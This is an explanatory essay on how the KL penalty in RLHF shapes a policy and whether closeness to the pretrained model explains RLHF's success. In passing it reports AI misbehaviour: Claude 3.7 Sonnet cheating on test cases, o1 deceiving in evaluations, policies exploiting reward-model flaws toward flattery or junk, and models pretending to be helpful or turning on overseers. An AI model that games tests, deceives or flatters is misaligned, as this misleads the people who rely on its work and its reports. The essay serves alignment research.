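# The KL penalty in RLHF as a test of whether the pretrained model explains its success

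## RLHF and the claim that pretraining explains its success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it is one of the steps that produced assistants such as ChatGPT. The usual training objective includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. Some researchers think this closeness to the starting model explains much of RLHF's success. They argue that the starting model had already learned a great deal from human writing about what people value, and that RLHF worked because it selected among the model's existing behaviours without moving it far from them. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. Experimenters can lower it or set it to zero and observe how the model's behaviour changes, so it seems possible to test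 this explanation.

### From text predictor to policy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it produces a reply by choosing one token after another. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, on a very large body of mostly human writing. If asked for a recipe, it may write one, or it may continue with several more requests for recipes, because web pages contain both.

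The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers to prompts and continue the same prediction training on them. The resulting SFT model is still a predictor, but it now predicts the kind of answer found in the examples.

Next, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred reply the higher score. The usual rule converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of one point gives about 73%.

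Reinforcement learning starts at this point. Developers copy the SFT model and call the copy the policy, the field's term for whatever picks the actions. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the rest less likely. The updated policy then generates new replies, and the process repeats.

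This loop raises a proxy reward, which is only an estimate of how good a reply is. To measure actual quality, researchers choose a more trustworthy score as a stand-in and call it the gold reward. The two scores mostly agree on replies like those the reward model was trained on. They may disagree on other replies, and reinforcement learning can push the language model toward those if their proxy reward is high. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward starts to fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes its symptoms in a language model as repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer.

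### The KL penalty

The common guard against this is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the policy and a fixed reference model. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. For two distributions P and Q over replies y, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over replies sampled from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

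Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan and only two replies are possible, one that praises the plan and one that points out the flaw. The reference model praises the plan 10% of the time. After some training, the policy praises it 50% of the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If the policy praised the plan 99% of the time, the divergence would be 2.22 nats. KL divergence is only loosely a distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result, from 0.51 to 0.37 nats in the 50% case.

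RLHF puts the policy π first and the reference model second, and the training objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the proxy reward and β is the penalty strength. Go back to the business plan and let the reward model give praise one point and criticism none, as it might if the raters enjoyed praise. With β at 1, a policy that stays exactly where it started scores 0.10, and the policy that praises half of the time scores 0.50 − 0.51, slightly below zero. Moving that far is not worth it. With β at 0.1 the half-praising policy scores 0.45 and the one that praises 99% of the time scores 0.77, so training heads for flattery. (There is an exact formula for where it ends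 up, which belongs to the next section.)

There are too many possible replies to enumerate, so implementations estimate the divergence from replies sampled from the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the reward is given once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty is applied to every token as the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for that token. Small differences add up over a long reply. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely than the reference model does, the two models' log-probabilities for the whole reply differ by about 9.8 nats, although no single token would look odd.

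β is a setting that the experimenter chooses. Drift, the KL divergence that the policy has accumulated from its starting model, is a result of the training. A low β permits large drift without forcing it.

The penalty also discourages departures from the reference model but seldom rules them out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, covers the exception: where the reference model gives a reply zero probability, the policy cannot give it any either. Language models almost never output an exact zero. If the reference model would write a reply once in a million tries, a policy that always writes that reply has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats. At a β of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14 reward points.

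The choice of reference model matters for the claim about pretraining. The reference is usually the SFT model, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In both cases, the penalty applies to divergence from a model that people have already tuned, so it can preserve what the base model learned from human text only to the extent that the tuning left it intact.

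### What people expected

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, describes his expectations from 2015 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible plan for aligning an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it toward highly rated actions. He also thought simple versions of this plan would run into difficulties and might prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well while its overseers could stop it, then turn on them too fast for anyone to correct. He left open whether these problems would become serious before or after AI had transformed society, and he worked on RLHF partly to get people working on solutions. In the discussion under the essay, he still expects models trained this way to pursue high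 ratings by any means that work, including harmful ones.

Christiano also recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's alignment team, had similar doubts. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) he writes that when he began the first project, which taught agents to play Atari games from human preferences, he thought it reasonably likely that it "wouldn't really work". He compared it to generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators that took years of accumulated tricks to train stably.

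Christiano calls that first project "surprisingly successful". Leike was more surprised by InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. RLHF raised its scores with human raters by as much as making the model over a hundred times larger would have, and Leike says a factor of five would have amazed him. Training took about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 episodes (an episode is one sampled reply with its score).

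This mainly refuted the more mundane worry, that a policy would exploit flaws in its reward model. A policy doesn't need to be very clever to stumble on such flaws, yet they did not spoil the assistants that people went on to build. Christiano's deeper worry concerns systems that can outmanoeuvre the people rating them, and Leike grants that nobody had yet faced that. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). The essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes alignment as improving along with capability, though too slowly for the rising stakes.

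People disagree about how much of a chat model's good behaviour comes from RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on highly rated outputs, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. Christiano saw a real but modest difference between them, and guessed that ChatGPT would have attracted about as much attention with supervised training on good dialogues. Others in the same discussion disagreed sharply and cited the erratic early Bing chatbot as an example of a model without RLHF, though they were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it. If Christiano is right, most of the good behaviour was in place before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning only had to preserve it.

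### Three explanations

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) gives the most careful statement of the pretraining-prior explanation, which it calls the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. A prompt conditions a base model by narrowing the range of texts it might be continuing. The hypothesis is that RLHF does the same, so that the trained model is still a predictor, now under a condition that the reward picked out. The rival possibility is that training has produced an agent that pursues reward. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and think a KL penalty should help to make it true. It could fail if training first led the model to predict a very helpful character, and gradient descent then kept only the part of that character that plans and optimizes.

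Even if the hypothesis holds, the prior includes bad behaviour as well as good. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits the conditions "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" about equally well. Human writing also contains many flatterers. The explanation therefore requires that good characters are the likely ones under the prior, and that training has not steered the model toward the others.

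People also disagree about whether the good prior is the pretrained model or the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay holds that a model is safe insofar as it reflects the distribution of real-world text, and that any tuning distorts this. Christiano replied that nearly all the differences under discussion came from SFT, and that he could not see what safety property a predictor of internet text has that a predictor of human demonstrators lacks. On his view, the KL penalty is right to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

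The weak-optimization explanation is that RLHF has worked because training has not pushed hard enough on the reward to expose the reward's errors. Hubinger's version also relies on the pretrained model. He argues that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning just bring out a persona the base model already contains, and he thinks developers were still largely in that regime in late 2025. He expects that enough training on long real-world tasks would create coherent agents with goals of their own. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from that source at 20–25%, the highest of his estimates for the three routes to misaligned goals he listed.

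Light training could hide a flaw in the reward model, because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a reply that the policy never samples. Suppose the SFT model would write a particular reward-fooling reply once in a million tries. If the policy did not drift toward that reply during training, it would appear at least once in only about a quarter of runs of 300,000 episodes.

Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning, with mixed results. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, lists bad signs in the first heavily trained models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on test cases, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. That is roughly what the weak-optimization explanation predicts. Over the second half of 2025, however, newer models did better even as the scale-up continued. He reports that small amounts of targeted training data brought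 one class of misbehaviour to essentially zero. His measure is an automated audit in which one model tests another and a third judges the results, and he calls it very imperfect.

The remaining explanation is that the feedback was good enough to teach the right thing. Leike argues that judging work is generally easier than doing it, so raters can steer a model toward answers they could not easily have written. On OpenAI's tasks, raters agreed with one another only 70–80% of the time, but random errors tend to average out over 50,000 comparisons. Errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer, or that are rare but enormous, do more harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a mathematical study of the KL penalty, examines the enormous errors. It concludes that the penalty alone cannot account for RLHF's success with faulty rewards, because that success also depends on extreme errors being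 very rare. Tests of several open reward models suggested that they are, at least for now. The feedback therefore gets some of the credit that the pretraining explanation would give to keeping the model close to its pretrained version.

### Loosening the tie

If the pretrained model explains RLHF's success, then weakening the policy's tie to that model should damage behaviour. An experimenter can lower β, drop the penalty or train for longer, and then plot the gold reward against drift from the pretrained model. The same can be done for a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice). Hubinger and colleagues list a similar question among their open problems, namely how signs of agency change with the amount of RLHF and the training regime. They add that their hypothesis is about how a model generalizes and has little bearing on how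 much reward it earns, so a gold-reward curve would be only part of the evidence needed.

Quality might decline smoothly, falling a little with each further nat of KL divergence. This is what we would most naturally expect if the prior explanation is right and the starting model supplies good behaviour roughly in proportion to how much of it remains. A smooth decline would also make β useful as a control, since a developer could notice quality starting to fall and raise β. But it is also compatible with the weak-optimization explanation, if the reward has many small errors that training exploits one by one, which is part of why the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

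Behaviour might instead hold steady over a range of drift and then deteriorate abruptly, perhaps because the policy had sampled the one-in-a-million reply and begun to repeat it, or perhaps because the planning machinery had become detached from the character, as Hubinger and colleagues describe. An abrupt change would suggest that behaviour had been good earlier because the policy had not been pushed far. This would be the worst of the three outcomes for safety, because experiments at modest drift would give no warning.

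If a policy trained without the penalty moved far from its starting point and still behaved well, that would be evidence against the prior as the main explanation and in favour of the feedback. The experimenter has to measure how far the policy moved, because PPO limits the size of each update even when β is zero. A run without the penalty can therefore end close to where it started, and good behaviour in such a run would not be evidence against the prior.

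## How the KL penalty reweights the reference model

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which is the unique policy that perfect training would reach. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's proxy reward and β is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The formula expresses the pretraining-prior explanation mathematically. It also shows how a modest change in β can produce a large change in behaviour, because β is in the exponent.

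### Deriving the optimum

Consider a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The sum would be a KL divergence if the numbers in the denominator added up to one. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

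$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the denominator equals Zπ*(y). Substituting gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, so training cannot change it. Training can only change the KL divergence between the policy and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, with a score of β ln Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the equivalent result that any other policy scores below π* by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

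We can also derive the formula from the condition for an optimum. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another must leave the objective unchanged. So r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward minus the reply's own penalty, must be the same for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives the reference probability times exp(r(y)/β) times a constant.

In the earlier example, the reference model praises the bad business plan 10% of the time, and the reward is one point for praise and none for criticism. The optimal policy praises the plan 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

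Z cancels when we compare two replies, which leaves a simple rule:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Only differences in reward matter, and only relative to β. Adding ten points to every reply changes nothing.

### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, so π* is the posterior. In the paper's derivation, the reward is never positive, and exp(r) is the probability that a reply is acceptable. If r is the log probability that a reply is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the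 optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over replies, conditional on the reply being inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all found the reply inoffensive.

One can sample from π* without training anything by drawing replies from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any reply can get. Korbak and colleagues treat this sort of filtering and KL-penalized reinforcement learning as two ways to approximate a posterior. The reference model wrote every reply that the filter keeps, and in this sense RLHF might only select among behaviours that the model already had.

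On the Bayesian reading, a reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that if the reference model gives every reply some probability, as language models in practice do, so does the optimal policy. The penalty therefore doesn't eliminate bad replies, which takes a different kind of evidence. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the probability of every reply that contains a curse by zero, and that of every other reply by one, eliminates the curses and preserves the relative probabilities of the other replies. This is equivalent to giving any reply that contains a curse a reward of minus infinity.

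Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to produce degenerate text, while Generative Distributional Control, which fits a similar target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF. If they are right, much of RLHF's success comes from whatever supplied the prior. But they acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, so their argument has little bearing on how much an accurate reward contributes.

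Not everyone accepts the posterior as a goal. One objection is that if the reward were right, the best reply would be good enough every time, and a developer who wanted variety could reward it. On this view, the penalty is a temporary measure that slows changes to the policy while the reward model is unreliable. Korbak and colleagues would keep the distribution even with a perfect reward, partly because the range of a model's answers can be used to measure its uncertainty. The disagreement depends largely on how good one expects feedback to become. Someone who doubts that people will ever reliably judge answers to hard questions has a lasting reason to keep the prior.

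The formula also does not prove Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis that the trained model is still a predictor under a new condition. It gives only an ideal policy's output probabilities on the training prompts. A network that had learned to plan for reward could produce the same probabilities on those prompts by a different mechanism and behave differently on others.

### Three replies

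Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference model gives a helpful one 90% of the time, a flattering one 9.9%, and junk 0.1%. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 8, so it slightly overrates flattery and badly overrates junk. The table shows the optimal policy at four penalty strengths.

| β | Helpful | Flattering | Junk | Drift (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
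| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 87% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 12% | 48% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.06% | 99.9% | 6.9 | 8.0 |

At β = 1, junk's multiplier is e⁸, about 2,981, which turns 0.001 into 2.98. The helpful reply's multiplier is e, which turns 0.90 into 2.45, and the flattering reply comes to 0.73. These add up to 6.16, so junk gets 48% of the probability. As a check, reward minus penalty is 1.82 points for all three replies, and an optimum requires them to be equal.

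Halving β from 4 to 2 does little harm, but halving it again raises the probability of junk from 3% to 48%, and a third halving makes nearly every reply junk. An experimenter who stopped at β = 2 might not expect this. The log odds of junk against the helpful reply, 7/β − 6.8, change smoothly with β, but a probability stays near zero while the odds are heavily against it and rises quickly as they approach even. The probability of junk is 16% at β = 1.3 and 84% at β = 0.8.

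*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for where such a crossing happens. Two replies are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. For junk and the helpful reply, this is 7/6.8, or about 1.03. In a small simulated problem with two high-reward regions, the rule predicted a crossing at about β = 0.132, and the region more likely under the optimized policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

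The decline in quality looks much less abrupt when we plot the same policies against drift from the reference model instead of β. Junk reaches 16% at 0.7 nats, 48% at 2.7, 84% at 5.3 and 99.9% at 6.9, which is close to a straight line. If an experiment reports only β, we can't tell whether quality falls suddenly or steadily with drift.

The example also shows a worse flaw replacing a milder one as β falls. Without junk, the flattering reply would overtake the helpful one at a β of about 0.45. With junk present, flattery peaks at about 16% and then shrinks, so a developer who tested only for flattery would see the problem fade.

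Replacing the reference model with one that gives all three replies equal probability shows how much the prior contributes. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that with a uniform reference, the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across replies regardless of their content. At β = 4, junk's share would then be 72%, compared with 0.6% under the actual reference model, and the whole difference comes from the low probability that model gives junk.

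### What β does not fix

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. In the three-reply example at β = 2, doubling the rewards would raise junk from 3% to 48%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper applying RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's replies had mean 0 and variance 1. They used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

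On that scale, a reply that scores one standard deviation higher gets its relative probability multiplied by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and by about 3 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.03. If the starting model's rewards followed a bell curve, the optimal policy's average reward would be 1/β standard deviations above the starting model's, at a drift of 1/(2β²) nats, which is 50 nats at β = 0.1 and over 500 at β = 0.03. No real distribution of rewards would keep its bell shape that far out. Still, with a weak penalty the optimum is probably far from the starting model, and how far a policy moves probably depends heavily on how long it trains. On their other tasks, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for only 6 and 10 nats.

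Under the same bell-curve assumption, the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the drift. Korbak and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers had found roughly this relationship during RLHF training, and that the Bayesian account did not yet explain it. The calculation only partly explains the finding, because it compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas the Anthropic team tracked policies that were still training.

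Stopping training early also limits drift, because the policy starts at the reference model and moves away from it during training. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far their training fell short of the optimum, using a model with 124 million parameters and a known reward, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy's reward was still well below the optimum for its drift, and further training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at small drifts, because at large ones almost none of the reference model's samples resemble what the optimal policy would write.

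The policy can also fall short of its optimum because training never samples some replies, such as the one-in-a-million reply that most runs of 300,000 episodes never produce. If junk were that rare under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would still write it about 42% of the time. If a run never sampled the junk, its good behaviour would reflect light training, even though the run had a KL penalty throughout.

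Chance matters as well. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different drifts, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target drift and let a controller adjust β as training went on:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

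The error e is the difference between the policy's drift and the target, divided by the target, and the clip function keeps it between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats e would be 0.5, but it is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. When drift is below the target, β falls by the same rule. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

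With a controller, the experimenter chooses the drift and the controller adjusts β to reach it. This makes runs comparable, but policies with the same drift can behave very differently. In the three-reply example, a policy that always flattered would have a drift of 2.3 nats, and so would one that wrote junk about 43% of the time and otherwise behaved like the reference model. We therefore have to read the replies to learn how the policy has changed.

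Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes for training reasoning. He notes that the popular library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller.

Even a fixed β may have no effect on average, depending on how the code applies the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled replies and using the estimate in training. The usual estimate is the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities. Subtracting it from the reward pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Putting it directly into the loss that the software differentiates has no effect on average, because the gradient of the policy's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's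 own samples. This average is zero because probabilities must always add up to one.

Shah and colleagues tested this by training two models on mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every value except 0.1. The models did not become steadily more restrained as β rose. Another common variant, popularized by the GRPO algorithm, puts a lower-variance estimate in the loss. It trained stably, but its gradient does not match that of the intended penalty, so such a run may not approach the optimum derived above.

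### Which model is the reference

The prior in the formula is whichever model the developers put in the penalty. They usually choose the SFT model, which is also used outside chat assistants. *DISA* (2026) reports this choice for training with automatically checked answers, and *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) penalizes a summarizer's distance from the fine-tuned model.

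Some papers use other reference models. In their main summarization runs, Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2, sampled a little more conservatively than usual. For continuing stories, they used GPT-2 fine-tuned on a collection of books. Shah and colleagues used the model each run started from, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. A paper may call such a reference the "base" model even though it is far from a pure text predictor.

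The tie to pretraining is therefore indirect. For any policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}\right]$$

The penalty acts only on the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. The policy's divergence from the base model also includes a term that measures how much more likely supervised fine-tuning made the replies the policy now writes, and no value of β limits that term. Suppose a base model answers a request 30% of the time and otherwise continues the text some other way, while the SFT model answers 99% of the time. A policy identical to the SFT model has no penalty, but that choice alone already puts it 1.1 nats from the base model.

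Lambert explains that InstructGPT's developers added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, because performance on public language benchmarks had dropped. The drop suggests that a KL penalty measured against the SFT model had not preserved everything the base model could do.

This limits what an experiment on β can show about pretraining. If behaviour gets worse when the penalty is weaker, the good behaviour that the penalty had preserved may have come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). That would fit Christiano's view that most of the relevant good behaviour was in place by the end of SFT, but it would not show that the behaviour came from human text in general.

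### Loss of diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the range of replies in the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* seems to support them by proving that the policy gives every reply some probability, so it cannot collapse onto a single one. But this guarantee is weak because the probability can be very small. In the three-reply example at β = 0.5, the helpful reply has a probability of 0.07%.

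*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, ICLR version) argues that the penalized objective itself causes the loss of diversity. Even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would end up with a narrow range of replies, because the target distribution is narrow.

When two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes that one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A reward model will almost never give exactly the same score to two replies that a person would consider about equally good, so the optimal policy in effect keeps only one.

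When two replies have equal rewards, their exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal policy as in the reference model. Equal rewards are usual when a checker gives one point to any correct answer. If the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times more often than another, so does the optimal policy, at every value of β.

To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with one point for either number. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one collapsed to a single number, and most of them settled on 1, which the starting model was already more likely to output. The formula fits the preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, because the optimal policy never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded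 answers. Something in the training process must also have contributed.

Other researchers explain the loss of diversity differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximization of average reward, which the penalty only opposes, so the result depends entirely on tuning β. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence from the policy to the target. That divergence averages over the policy's own samples, so it barely penalizes a policy for ignoring part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the direction matters when the model is too simple to fit the target, and that a flexible model which reaches the optimum reproduces the whole target, including rare replies. The two accounts can both hold if the target is narrow and training fails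 to reproduce even that narrow target, as seems to have happened in the runs that settled on 2.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to remedy this. Among replies that score above a threshold, they pick a likely one as an anchor. They give each of the others the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's probability to that reply's probability under the reference model. This cancels the reference model's preferences among good replies, so the optimal policy gives them all equal probability. With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced the two numbers about equally often. On creative questions for a chat model, the method's two versions scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model they had not trained against, while two standard algorithms scored 1.32 and 1.28. The method also did better on most of the diversity measures.

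The remedy depends on the reward correctly identifying good replies. In the three-reply example with a threshold of one point, all three count as good, and the optimal policy would write junk a third of the time at any β. With the ordinary penalty at β = 4, junk's share was 0.6%, because the policy still reflected the reference model's preference against it.

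## What early experiments produced without the penalty

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring replies, however unlikely they are under the reference model. Researchers saw the practical effects between 2016 and 2020, when penalizing a text or music generator for diverging from its pretrained version was a new idea. Their models, tiny by current standards, wrote melodies, short story continuations and summaries of Reddit posts. These results help explain why the penalty became standard, but they are weak evidence about what a current assistant would do without it.

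In a forerunner of RLHF, *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as staying in key, and penalized it for straying from a frozen copy of itself. In one run they kept the rules but dropped the penalty. By the end of that run, the policy's notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy, about the same as a random guess among the 38 possible actions. This measures only how likely the melodies were under the frozen copy, so they may still have followed the rules well. Listeners preferred the penalized policies' melodies to the original network's, but they were not asked about the unpenalized policy's.

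### GPT-2 with and without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue book passages either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each of these four tasks, people chose the best of four candidate texts, and a reward model learned from their choices.

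Before involving people, they tested the method on the classifier reward mentioned in the previous section. The classifier was trained to distinguish positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and the reward was its log odds that a text was positive. The policy was given 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. In runs with a smaller GPT-2, they plotted this reward against drift. The further they let the policy drift, the more reward it earned, and they note that the samples became less natural. But they did not quantify naturalness, so the curve shows the rise in proxy reward but not where the text stopped being worth reading.

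At 10 nats of drift, the level chosen for the cheerful task, the policy still wrote ordinary prose. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.4 nats per token, so a typical token was about one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model had them ask for an officer, while the tuned policy had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them. Raters preferred the continuations of a policy trained on only 5,000 human comparisons to the starting model's 88% of the time.

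Training on the review classifier with no penalty produced a policy that gave the same answer to every prompt in the published samples, including one about whether a man had really been aboard an aircraft that exploded. The answer included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, under the classifier, that the text is positive.

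Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which still encouraged variety but no longer favored text to which GPT-2 assigned high probability. They set a target entropy of 30 nats, roughly that of choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at every step. The outputs varied from sample to sample and scored just as high, but they were still gibberish, built from a small stock of words and phrases such as "instantly" and "Love this ride". The penalty had therefore been supplying GPT-2's information about which strings of words are English, as well as encouraging variety. Starting from pretrained weights was not enough to keep either policy fluent.

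A small β is enough to prevent this because nonsense is improbable at almost every token. If the reference model gave each token of a 24-token nonsense string a probability of 0.001, a policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence from the reference model of 24 × 6.9, or about 166 nats. At a β of 0.1, the penalty would be 16.6 points, twice the reward the gibberish received.

### What the raters did not judge

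Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. On the two story tasks it was also part of the task, because they asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance.

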